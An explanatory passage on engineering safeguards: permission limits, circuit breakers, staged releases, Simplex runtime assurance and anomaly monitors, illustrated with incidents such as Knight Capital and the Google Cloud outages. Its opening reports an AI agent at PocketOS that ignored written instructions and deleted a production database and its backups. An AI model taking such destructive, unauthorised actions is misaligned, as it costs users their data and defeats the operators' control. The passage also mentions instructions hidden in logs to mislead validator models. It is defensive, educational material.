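Retellings also differ on why the backups were lost. Jarmak attributes their loss to shared credentials, but the first-hand accounts describe a closer link between the data and the backups. Crane writes that Railway kept both in the same volume, and by February 2026 Railway's documentation had warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab describes a "cascading delete", in which deleting the volume automatically deleted the records that depended on it and made the backups appear unavailable. One command therefore removed both the data and the means of restoring them, and the agent did not need permission to open a second store.

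PocketOS fell back on a copy that was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had their reservations. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. It eventually recovered all of it from a copy that the agent's request could not delete. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not a customer has set up backups, and a staff reply in the company's forum, under *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, attributes the recovery to a snapshot.

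Another barrier, a 48-hour delay before erasing a deleted volume, was missing only on the route the agent took. Railway applied the delay when a customer deleted a volume through its website, but erased the volume at once when a program sent the request directly. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so the delay would have left plenty of time to stop the erasure. Railway now applies the delay to both routes and to backups.

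Delayed deletion covers only commands the host can intercept, which is one reason an agent's work is usually harder to undo than this. The forum thread began with a customer who had deleted data with a command inside the database and hoped for the same rescue as PocketOS. The reply was that the cases were very different, because Railway's safeguard covers the deletion of a whole volume. In another thread, *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help after replacing a volume and learned that the grace period applies to a deleted volume but not to a wiped one.

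The agent also had written instructions not to run destructive commands without permission, but it deleted the volume anyway. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". Afterwards the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation of its action is weak evidence of what led to it, but the choice of barrier does not depend on that explanation. A narrower token, a delay or a backup the agent could not reach would have limited the damage whatever the agent's reasoning.

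### Limits, circuit breakers and Knight Capital

Engineers can limit the quantity of consequential actions when a system has to take them all day and permission can't be withheld. A rate limit caps the number of actions in a given period, and a spending limit caps their total value. A rate limit alone only slows the damage, which continues until someone intervenes. A circuit breaker stops the system when a measurement crosses a threshold, and keeps it stopped until someone has checked it.

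Limits of this kind are compulsory in American stock trading. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. A broker must have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they would take the broker or a customer over a pre-set credit or capital threshold. The controls must also block orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake.

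Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, did not have adequate controls. On 1 August 2012 it made millions of unwanted trades in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the causes, in a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings:

1. Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003.
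2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused the flag, or software switch, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
4. When the programme opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, it kept sending orders that had already been filled.

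The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight was left holding $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing another $3.15 billion worth of shares.

A simple limit would have caught this sequence, even though nobody could reasonably have put it on a list of hazards. The unexplained trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes, so at that rate a connected limit would have been reached almost immediately. The SEC also suggests comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight had a cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price, but it did not apply to orders received before the market opened, and all 212 orders were received before then.

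Instead, Knight relied on people. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails saying "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The main risk screen did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff looked for the cause while the router continued to trade. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. A circuit breaker could have stopped the orders despite the wrong diagnosis.

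Knight had already had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to set real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised Knight for not considering whether it could stop erroneous orders regardless of which system sent them or why. Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

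Choosing the threshold is the difficult part of using a limit. The threshold has to allow for the busiest legitimate day, so a failure can do that much damage before the limit takes effect. A shop that normally refunds $3,000 a day but needs to refund $20,000 a day after Christmas could use a lower limit for most of the year.

### Staged release and Google's blank fields

In a staged release, a company sends a change to a small group of machines, waits, and compares their behaviour with that of the other machines. If crashes or errors increase, software halts the release. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases for its rules after its outage.

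The first group of machines to receive a change has to be large enough for a fault to appear. If the change crashes one machine in 1,000, the group needs about 3,000 machines for a 95% chance of at least one crash (the 3/*n* rule). Those machines also have to do whatever triggers the fault during the waiting period, which is harder to arrange.

Google Cloud's outage of June 2025 shows why. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from an affected customer, reproduces Google's incident report. Service Control, a program Google runs in each of its regions, checks whether a customer's request is authorised and within quota (the amount of use the customer is allowed). On 29 May, Google added a new type of quota check and released the code region by region. A mistake in the code would crash the program if a policy had blank fields, but the faulty lines ran only when a policy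 used the new check. No such policy existed yet, so the release reached every region without those lines running.

On 12 June, someone added a quota policy with blank fields. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google's database copied the policy to every region within seconds. Service Control read it, crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region at once. Google had released the code in stages, but it did not do the same with the policy data that activated the code.

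Knight had made a similar mistake. It installed its new code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but the programme that used the code did not open until 1 August. At both companies, the gradual rollout gave no evidence about the part that failed. Google has since promised to spread global data changes gradually, even when the business wants them everywhere immediately. It also promised to put changes to critical programs behind feature flags, which keep new code off until engineers turn it on region by region. Google says a flag would have exposed its mistake before it reached customers.

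Google had an emergency switch for the new check. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and had turned the check off everywhere within 40. But in some of the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed. Recovery in one of those regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

Service Control is itself a barrier, since it enforces quotas that stop one customer from using too much of a shared system. When it crashed, it blocked legitimate requests as well. Google now plans to let requests through if a check fails, which engineers call failing open. This is reasonable for a quota, where the worst result is usually too much traffic for a while, but if an identity check failed open, anybody could get in. An engineer who adds a barrier therefore has to decide what should happen when it breaks.

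### Barriers that fall together

Several barriers are much better than one if they fail independently. Suppose each of two barriers fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 times. But if one in ten of each barrier's failures has a cause that disables both, they fail together slightly more than once in 1,000 times. A third barrier with the same weakness would hardly change this rate, but an independent one that also fails once in 100 times would reduce it to about one in 100,000.

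Google's June outage was a common-cause failure. Regions that looked like separate cells, each with its own Service Control and database, failed together because they ran the same version of the program and received the same data. The outage also took down Google's public status page, and the company needed about an hour to post its first report. Some customers' monitoring also failed because it ran on Google Cloud.

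Physical barriers can share a cause of failure just as easily. In October 2026, a Google data centre in the cloud region europe-west2 lost power (Google Cloud, 2026). It had two main power feeds, a standby supply, diesel generators, and batteries that could carry the load for about five minutes while the generators started. Two controllers, one active and one on standby, were responsible for starting the generators.

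Engineers had disconnected feed B for repairs when an underground cable fault cut feed A. The sensors for feed B were on the utility's side of the open circuit breaker, so they still detected voltage although no power from that feed could reach the building. Both controllers used these sensors and ran identical logic, which did not check whether the breaker was closed, so neither started the generators. When staff tried to switch the building to another supply remotely, the control system blocked them because of the same reading. The batteries ran out before staff could transfer the load to the standby supply in another way.

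The second controller would have helped if the first had broken down, but it offered no protection against a mistake in the logic they shared. A controller that measured voltage on the building's side of the breaker would have detected the loss of power whatever its cause.

The failure also spread beyond its intended boundary. The building belonged to one of three zones in the region, and Google designs regional services to survive the loss of a zone. But work from the failed zone moved to the other two so quickly that it filled their spare capacity, and some programs in those zones still depended on components in the zone without power. The main disruption lasted just over six hours. A cell contains a failure only if the neighbouring cells can run without it and have enough capacity to serve its customers.

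At PocketOS, the shared element was a credential that worked for domains, staging and production. The people who set these up had assumed a separation that nothing enforced. Jarmak recommends that no credential available to an agent should be able, directly or indirectly, to delete backups, overwrite them or shorten how long they are kept. The agent can still have read access to the date of the latest backup and the result of the latest restoration test.

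Adding another AI model as a reviewer may not provide independence either. Jarmak points out that the reviewer may share the first model's training biases and read the same misleading documents. A spending limit in a payment service has neither weakness, but it doesn't stop mistakes that fall under the limit.

### What narrow permissions cost

Barriers make a system somewhat less useful. Cells need spare capacity, delayed deletion needs storage, and staged release delays urgent security updates. Huang and Zhou describe the central problem for agents as finding the tightest sandbox in which an agent can still do its job.

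Restricting what an agent can see may also make its decisions worse. Jarmak cites a practitioner's account of running agents inside a company for a year. Agents with very narrow permissions made decisions from partial information, while those with broad permissions could turn small mistakes into large ones. An agent that can see an error message but not the configuration behind it may choose the wrong repair.

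Jarmak proposes separating permission to read from permission to write. An agent investigating a failed software release, for example, can read the configuration, the logs and the version now running, but cannot change them. If it concludes that the company should return to an earlier version, it submits a proposal naming the service, the version and the expected effect. A person or a separate program approves that one operation, and the permission expires once the operation is complete. The agent has all the information it needs for the diagnosis, but a wrong diagnosis cannot change the system without approval.

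An agent can leak anything it can read, so sensitive records need protection even from read-only access. Reading a credential may also be enough to gain write access. The PocketOS agent gained the power to delete by reading a credential in a file. Limits on writing therefore hold only if the files an agent can read contain no working credentials.

Huang and Zhou warn that users who see too many approval requests begin to approve them by reflex. They suggest blocking the most dangerous actions, allowing low-risk ones automatically and sending only the rest to a person. Jarmak suggests asking for approval of a meaningful decision, such as a complete deployment plan for one service, instead of every command within it. Some platforms make this difficult because they offer only broad permissions. A company can put its own small program between the agent and such a platform. The program holds the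 powerful credential and accepts only a few types of request.

The evidence for these recommendations is mostly incidents and practitioners' accounts. Jarmak found no controlled comparison of agents with and without such barriers, so nobody can say how much harm they prevent on average. Testing an individual barrier is easier, because the tester does not have to imagine why an agent would misbehave. In Jarmak's procedure, the tester attempts the forbidden action with the agent's ordinary credentials and confirms that the system refuses it. The tester then uses the temporary permission to check that the intended action works and that neighbouring destructive actions still fail. The company has to repeat the test after every change to a role, a permission or the platform, because any of these can invalidate the result.

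## How can a simple verified controller overrule a complex one?

When a payment service refuses a refund, nothing more happens. A car travelling at 15 m/s keeps moving after something refuses a command, so a barrier for a moving machine needs a substitute command of its own. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha published a design that supplies one, called the Simplex architecture. It combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other, as Crenshaw (2008) puts it in a dissertation that Sha supervised. The design has three parts:

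- A complex controller runs the machine in normal operation. It may be a neural network that nobody can verify.
- A backup controller is simple enough for engineers to prove what it does. It might only brake.
- A decision module checks each command from the complex controller and hands control to the backup when necessary.

Engineers call this approach runtime assurance, because it relies on checks during operation as well as on analysis beforehand.

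### The recoverable region

The decision module must switch to the backup while the backup can still help. Engineers therefore first calculate the backup's recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup, if it took over now, would keep the machine safe until it reached a stable condition. For a car approaching a wall, the state consists of its distance from the wall and its speed. A car 5 m from the wall at 15 m/s is already outside the region because its brakes can't stop it in time.

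The switching rule follows from this definition. Let *R* be the recoverable region and suppose the machine's current state *x* is inside it. At each check, the decision module predicts the state *x*′ that the complex controller's command would produce by the next check.

1. If *x*′ is in *R*, the module lets the command through, and the machine is still in *R* at the next check.
2. If *x*′ is outside *R*, the backup takes over at once. It can still recover, because *x* is in *R*, and the machine stays in *R* while it does so.

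A machine that starts in *R* therefore never leaves it. The proof does not depend on how the complex controller arrived at its command, so it covers programming errors, hostile inputs and situations missing from the training data.

### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The backup brakes at 6 m/s², and 0.2 seconds pass between the switch and the start of braking. The car covers 15 × 0.2 = 3 m during the delay and 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 m while braking, so the backup must take over at least 21.75 m before the obstacle. For any speed *v*, delay *δ* and braking *a*, the recoverable region contains every distance *d* that satisfies

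*d* ≥ *vδ* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 30 m/s, the required distance is 81 m.

The decision module needs a little more room because it doesn't check continuously. If it checks every 0.1 seconds and the complex controller commands the car to hold its speed, the car will be 1.5 m closer at the next check, so the module must switch if the distance is below 23.25 m. If the command is to accelerate at 3 m/s², the car will also be faster at the next check, and the threshold rises to about 24.1 m.

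Stopping the car counts as safe in the example, but it would be dangerous on a railway crossing, so engineers also have to choose carefully which state the backup should bring the car to.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

With Simplex, the complex controller has full control up to the edge of the region, and then the car brakes hard. Engineers can use a control barrier function to intervene earlier and more gently. This is a function *h* of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the braking car, a suitable function is

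*h* = *s* − *v*²/(2*a*)

where *s* is the distance that will remain when a correction takes effect. At the switching point of 21.75 m, *s* is 18.75 m and *h* is zero. A program called a safety filter allows a command only if

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

where *γ* is a positive constant that the engineers choose. The margin *h* may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. It can never fall below *h*(0)*e*<sup>−*γt*</sup>, where *h*(0) is the margin at the start, so a positive margin never becomes negative. If a proposed command breaks the inequality, the filter replaces it with the closest command that satisfies it.

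For the car, *s* shrinks at the rate *v*, and the speed changes at the rate *u*, the commanded acceleration. This gives d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *vu*/*a*, and the inequality becomes

*u* ≤ *a*(*γh*/*v* − 1)

With *γ* = 1 per second and a speed of 15 m/s, the two designs compare as follows:

| Distance to obstacle | Margin *h* | Simplex | Barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 18.25 m | No intervention | Acceleration of at most 1.3 m/s² |
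| 36.75 m | 15 m | No intervention | No acceleration |
| 29.25 m | 7.5 m | No intervention | Braking of at least 3 m/s² |
| 21.75 m | 0 | Backup brakes at 6 m/s² | Braking of at least 6 m/s² |

If the complex controller commands a constant speed at 29.25 m, the filter changes the command to braking at 3 m/s². A command to brake at 4 m/s² passes unchanged. A larger *γ* delays the intervention. With *γ* = 5 per second, the filter does not alter a constant-speed command until the car is 24.75 m away.

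Barrier functions are harder to use on more complicated machines. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the filter must solve an optimisation problem in every control period. It may not finish in time, and there may be no solution if constraints conflict. Near the edge of the region, small fluctuations can switch the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out motors and brakes. Finding a valid function for a machine with nonlinear motion and limited actuators remains an open problem.

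Another alternative is to take a weighted average of the two controllers' commands. But the commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average can send the vehicle straight into it.

### What can void the guarantee

The guarantee covers any output of the complex controller, provided that the state estimate, the model of motion and the backup are right, and that the decision module and the switch work. Even if the decision module follows its rule exactly, the car in the example can crash if any other condition fails.

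Suppose the road is slippery and the brakes achieve only 3 m/s² instead of 6. The backup takes over at 21.75 m as planned, and the car hits the obstacle at 10.6 m/s. If the brakes work but the car's sensors overestimate the distance by 5 m, the backup takes over at 16.75 m and the car hits the obstacle at 7.7 m/s.

A missed obstacle is worse, because the decision module then calculates a large margin and approves full speed. If both controllers rely on the same perception software, one mistake disables both the complex controller and its safeguard (a common-cause failure). Some designs switch to the simple controller when a statistical anomaly detector raises an alarm, but this protects the car only in cases the detector recognises.

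One remedy is to give the safeguard its own, simpler perception system. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, which uses a classical geometric algorithm to find obstacles in data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Engineers can prove that the algorithm detects any obstacle at distance *x* whose height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings.

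This bound also determines how fast the car may drive. Suppose, with invented values, that *k* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.2 m. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle 0.8 m tall from 30 m away. With the brakes from the example, a car driving at up to 17.8 m/s can stop within that distance. For an obstacle 0.6 m tall, detection is guaranteed only from 20 m and the maximum speed falls to 14.3 m/s, so a car driving at 15 m/s is not guaranteed to stop in time.

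The proof also assumes that obstacles stand still or move away and that no sensor fails, so a dirty lidar could invalidate it. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose AI models. They warn that perception errors carry over into the explicit world model that the safety checks use. They recommend that perception software report "unknown" when its assumptions no longer hold, instead of passing on a doubtful detection as fact.

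### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on fighter jets since 2014. It works like Simplex, with the pilot as the complex controller. A pilot may lose consciousness in a tight turn, lose track of which way is up or concentrate on a target for too long. Auto GCAS does not have to detect which of these has happened.

The system uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on a digital terrain map. It builds a profile of the highest points ahead and constantly calculates a recovery trajectory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If that trajectory would hit the terrain profile, the system takes over and flies the recovery. As in Simplex, the system tests the path of the backup manoeuvre rather than the pilot's current path, so a jet can dive steeply without triggering it as long as there is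 still room to pull up. Late intervention matters in a fighter because pilots have to fly low and manoeuvre hard in training.

Development tests covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. By the 3/*n* rule, that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.18%, if the tests resembled real emergencies. The Air Force had installed the system on more than 600 F-16s by 2016.

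The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits Auto GCAS with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. The latest confirmed save in that count was in July 2020. The system was still in use in March 2026, when Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) showed a technician servicing its components.

DefenceTalk reports that the Air Force had 34 F-16 accidents of this type between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. That is about 2.6 accidents a year, compared with roughly 1.6 saves a year between 2014 and mid-2020. The rates are close enough to make the saves believable, but they do not measure how many crashes the system prevented, because the fleet and its missions changed.

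As the theory predicts, Auto GCAS protects against the terrain in its database but not against other aircraft, because it has no estimate of where they are. AFRL attributes about 24% of F-16 losses to mid-air collisions. The laboratory developed an extended version of Auto GCAS that also prevents these collisions and tested it successfully in 2017, but could not put it into service because the aircraft lacked a suitable encrypted data link for sharing their positions.

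### A standard for aircraft

Developers must normally show, before an aircraft flies, that its software meets its requirements. This is rarely possible for a neural network. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, sets out runtime assurance as an alternative for functions too complex to assure in advance. It also covers commercial software that was not built to aerospace standards.

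The standard still requires the conventional work, but concentrates it on a smaller part of the system. The components that provide the runtime assurance must meet whatever level of design assurance a safety assessment requires, according to AI Standards Hub's *ASTM F 3269*. The standard also sets requirements for determining the safe boundaries. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, a group that included Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing staff, explained the thinking behind the revision while it was in progress. The standard's title referred to unmanned aircraft at that stage, but the 2021 edition broadened it to aircraft in general.

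### Making the backup less cautious

A backup can be so cautious that the machine becomes useless. Perception Simplex makes an emergency stop for any obstacle near the car's path that the complex layer missed, even if the obstacle is in the next lane. To avoid stopping for obstacles in other lanes, the safety layer needs lane positions, but the complex layer detects lanes with an unverifiable neural network, and safety standards prohibit using such information in a safety layer.

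Bansal and colleagues argue that an exception is justified if the lane detector and the obstacle detector are independent, which they define as neither feeding into the other. The original guarantee covers only failures of obstacle detection. A car with faulty lane detection could drift into oncoming traffic, so that fault was already outside the guarantee. In Synergistic Simplex, the safety layer brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for obstacles in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest.

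They tested the design in a driving simulator, in daylight and without traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the complex controller's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each design had ten runs per scenario:

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Complex controller alone | Collided in all 10 runs | Completed all 10 routes |
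| Perception Simplex | No collisions, no routes completed | No collisions, 1 route completed |
| Synergistic Simplex | No collisions, no routes completed | No collisions, 7 routes completed |

Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 26%, so the case for safety depends on the proof. The tests mainly show that the car made fewer unnecessary stops. In a separate simulator, the safety layer sent the obstacle's position back to the planner so it could choose another route before the backup intervened. The car completed 29 of 39 routes.

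The exception makes the car less safe when both detectors fail. Perception Simplex would still brake for the obstacle, but Synergistic Simplex may wrongly place it in the next lane. Suppose a lane fault leads to an unsafe action 20% of the time, an unprotected obstacle fault does so 50% of the time, and half of all lane faults also mislead the safety layer. With both faults present, Bansal and colleagues' formulas give a 60% chance of unsafe action without a safety layer, 20% with Perception Simplex and 40% with Synergistic Simplex. They call the added risk marginal, but its size depends on these probabilities. Their definition of independence also allows both detectors to use the same camera and lidar, which makes them more likely to fail together.

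### Recoverable regions built at run time

A recoverable region that has to be valid in all conditions is small, because it must allow for the worst of them. Jäger and colleagues reduced this problem for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path on a pavement. They calculated a separate region for each range of path curvature in advance, which took about 100 minutes per backup controller on a laptop. While driving, the robot estimates which curvatures lie ahead and counts a state as recoverable only if it is in all the corresponding regions. The decision takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and took at most 4.13 milliseconds, within a 50-millisecond control period.

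The robot also has two backup controllers. One can recover from a wider range of states, while the other drives faster and usually recovers sooner. The decision module can start with the first and switch to the second once the robot reaches a state from which the second can recover.

In simulations that used the same equations of motion as the proof, the researchers reversed the complex controller's steering for three seconds in each run, but the robot never strayed more than 0.982 m from its path. The decision module predicted only one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead.

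The same rule failed on the real robot, which strayed by up to 11.4 m. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Jäger and colleagues compensated by predicting further ahead, so that the backup took over earlier. When predicting 0.5 seconds ahead, the robot still exceeded the 1 m limit in 3 of 43 interventions when it used both backups. At 0.75 seconds, it stayed within 0.69 m in every test. They then let a neural network drive the robot on an urban test track, with the system predicting 0.6 seconds ahead, and the largest deviation in three runs was 0.41 m.

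The longer prediction is a safety margin that Jäger and colleagues found by trial, and no proof shows that it is large enough for another surface or a heavier load. They suggest adding the missing effects to the equations, which would restore the proof for those effects.

### Safe commands that ruin the mission

Even a perfect Simplex system protects only the properties its engineers specified. A delivery vehicle can avoid every collision and still skip a required stop, enter a restricted area or run out of fuel. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) added such requirements to the decision module, which predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the vehicle would become unsafe or could no longer complete its mission.

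In tests that injected faulty high-level commands into 108 simulated drives, the vehicle completed 44% of its missions both without protection and with a conventional Simplex system, which detected none of the mission faults. With the mission-level check, it completed 73%. The success rate rose from 52% when the check predicted one step ahead to 72% with four steps, but hardly improved with six or eight. With four steps, the check also rejected about 8% of acceptable commands on drives without faults.

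In all 30 of the remaining failures, the fallback had taken over but could not save the mission. In 24 of them, the vehicle also violated a driving-safety limit, such as the minimum distance to another vehicle. The fallback slows down and follows the lane, and Tsai and Hariri conclude that it needs more power to recover. Their switching rule checks where the complex controller's command would lead, but not whether the fallback could still recover from there. Without a recoverable region, the decision module can correctly reject a command and still have no better command to replace it with.

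### Can the pattern protect cloud infrastructure?

An AI agent that manages cloud servers can issue commands as strange as those from a neural network driving a car. It might open a database to the whole internet to fix a connection problem, and its permissions might allow this. A Simplex-style safeguard would need a model of what each change will do, but no equation predicts the effects of a new firewall rule the way *v*²/(2*a*) predicts a braking distance. The effects depend on what other programs do and what the company needs.

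He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, replace the verified check with a panel of AI models. The agent cannot change anything itself. It submits a proposed change, together with the observations and reasoning behind it, and the system selects two, four or seven validators according to the risk. The validators come from different model families and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. They can only read and vote. A separate program, the execution gate, carries out the change if the votes satisfy these conditions:

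- The weighted sum of the approvals reaches a threshold that rises with the risk. Each vote counts in proportion to the validator's past reliability and its calibrated confidence.
- No validator in a critical role has rejected the change with high confidence.
- The validators' past mistakes are not too closely correlated. The limit becomes stricter as the risk rises.
- Valid signatures tie every vote to this particular change, its evidence and the current state of the system.

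The risk score is the largest of three terms: the product of blast radius and privilege, irreversibility, and data sensitivity, with adjustable weights on the last two. The score then increases if evidence is missing. Taking the maximum means an irreversible deletion can score high even if it affects only one file, which avoids a weakness of Muruaga's weighted sum.

He and Yu tested the system on invented infrastructure changes. The main results come from 120 unsafe and 250 safe scenarios, with five trials of each:

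| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| Agent reviews its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using a single model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Semantic Quorum Assurance | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The diverse panel took a median of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk. The single-model panel did no better at stopping unsafe changes than an agent reviewing its own work, so diversity accounts for much of the improvement. In a separate simulation, He and Yu varied the correlation between the validators' mistakes. The rate of unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% with no correlation to 8.4% with full correlation.

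He and Yu describe their system as an analogue of Simplex, but only part of it offers a comparable guarantee. If the gate works, its keys are secure and every change has to pass through it, no change can happen without the required votes. Whether an approved change is safe is still a matter of probability. Simplex blocks a dangerous command every time, however often the controller repeats it. If an agent submitted 100 unsafe changes to He and Yu's system, and each had an independent 0.3% chance of approval, the chance of at least one passing would be about 26%. The measured rate may also understate the risk in real use, because the scenarios came from templates, He and Yu assigned the labels, and the main results leave out the ambiguous cases.

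Bad inputs can also mislead the validators, which all depend on a description of the system that the control software prepares and on evidence that the agent collected. If the description is out of date, they may all approve the same harmful change. An attacker may also hide instructions in a log file that the validators read. To reduce this risk, He and Yu use structured inputs and varied models, but they acknowledge that it remains.

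For some operations, engineers can get closer to the original Simplex. With a delay like Railway's, the state after a deletion remains recoverable for 48 hours. A simple program can check that the delay applies and that the agent cannot shorten it, and refuse the deletion otherwise.

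## How can a monitor notice something nobody described?

A Simplex safeguard can fail if a camera misses an obstacle, because the decision module then relies on wrong information about the road. A program that checks only for listed faults won't detect this error if it isn't on the list, so engineers also build monitors from a description of normal operation. The monitor scores each new observation by how far it departs from that description and raises an alarm when the score is too high. Recognising data that differ in kind from the training data is called out-of-distribution detection.

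A monitor can notice a failure nobody predicted, but only if the failure changes something the monitor measures. A robot that puts the wrong medicine on a tray may move normally, so a monitor that tracks only its movement could miss the error. Conversely, a robotaxi that meets its first horse-drawn carriage is in an abnormal situation but may handle it well.

### Scoring departures from normal

One kind of score uses distance. A neural network turns each camera image into a long list of numbers, called features, and similar scenes usually have similar features. Engineers record the features of many normal scenes and measure how far a new scene *x* lies from them. The Mahalanobis distance *d* allows for how much each feature normally varies:

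*d*² = (*x* − *μ*)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*x* − *μ*)

where *μ* is the average of the normal scenes and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how the features vary separately and together. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a departure of 5 adds 25 to *d*² in the first and only 0.25 in the second. If normal scenes form several separate clusters, the distance to the nearest recorded scenes works better than the distance to a single average.

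These features come from a network trained for another task, which may have discarded information that task did not need. A network trained to tell cars from lorries might give a fallen tree nearly the same features as a lorry. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues on similar grounds that a classifier's features and uncertainty do not measure whether an input is out-of-distribution.

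Another kind of score uses prediction error. The monitor predicts the next observation from the current one and the robot's action, then compares the prediction with what happens. If the gripper should be lifting a cup and the cup stays on the table, the error is large. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) divides the squared error by the sum of two variances, one for random noise and one for disagreement among five predictors. This prevents alarms in situations that are always hard to predict. It also lowers the score in unfamiliar situations, where the predictors disagree most, so a designer who wants alarms there has to monitor the disagreement separately.

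Reconstruction error works similarly for single images. A network learns to compress normal images and rebuild them, and a badly rebuilt image counts as abnormal. Other networks estimate directly how probable an image is, but one trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher probability than clothing. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) attributes such results to errors in the networks' estimates.

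Disagreement between models can also serve as an anomaly score by itself. Several networks trained separately tend to agree on situations that were common in their training data and to disagree elsewhere. Sampling several actions from one model and measuring their spread takes less computation, but it still slows the model down. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection in robots, found that sampling ten actions instead of one made two robot models 1.5 and 2.2 times slower. Common-cause failures are a risk here too, and *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns of them when models share data and representations.

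Checks of physical or logical consistency don't depend on training data. A pedestrian cannot move 30 m between two camera frames, a ledger has to balance, and a car's wheels should turn at a rate that matches its movement (a wheel-slip check raised an alarm in the Cruise crash). Google's generator controllers lacked such a check for the open circuit breaker. Zheng and colleagues recommend that the interface between two components specify units, coordinate systems and how long each piece of information remains valid, which a monitor can then check. Engineers still have to write down each relation, but one relation can expose many different faults.

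### Turning a score into an alarm

Conformal calibration sets the alarm threshold from examples of normal operation. Engineers record *n* successful runs, note the highest score in each and sort these scores from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate of at most *α*, they set the threshold at the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. With 99 runs and *α* = 5%, this is the 95th score. A new successful run is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it has a 5% chance of ranking in the top five and causing a false alarm. This holds for any score, whatever its distribution. But a rate of 5% requires at least 19 successful runs, and a rate of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999.

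The argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and the new run could just as well have been one of the recorded ones. It therefore doesn't cover a run in the first snowfall, on a new task, after a software update or with a sensor that is slowly wearing out. Successive video frames can't be treated as separate runs either, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

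Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that produced random numbers would satisfy it but, at *α* = 5%, would detect only 5% of failures. The stated rate is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the threshold from one set of 99 runs may give a false-alarm rate somewhat above 5%.

*SAFE* applies a version of this method to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Its threshold changes during the run and at each moment equals the average score of successful runs plus a margin. The margin is wide enough that at most a share *α* of successful runs should ever cross the threshold.

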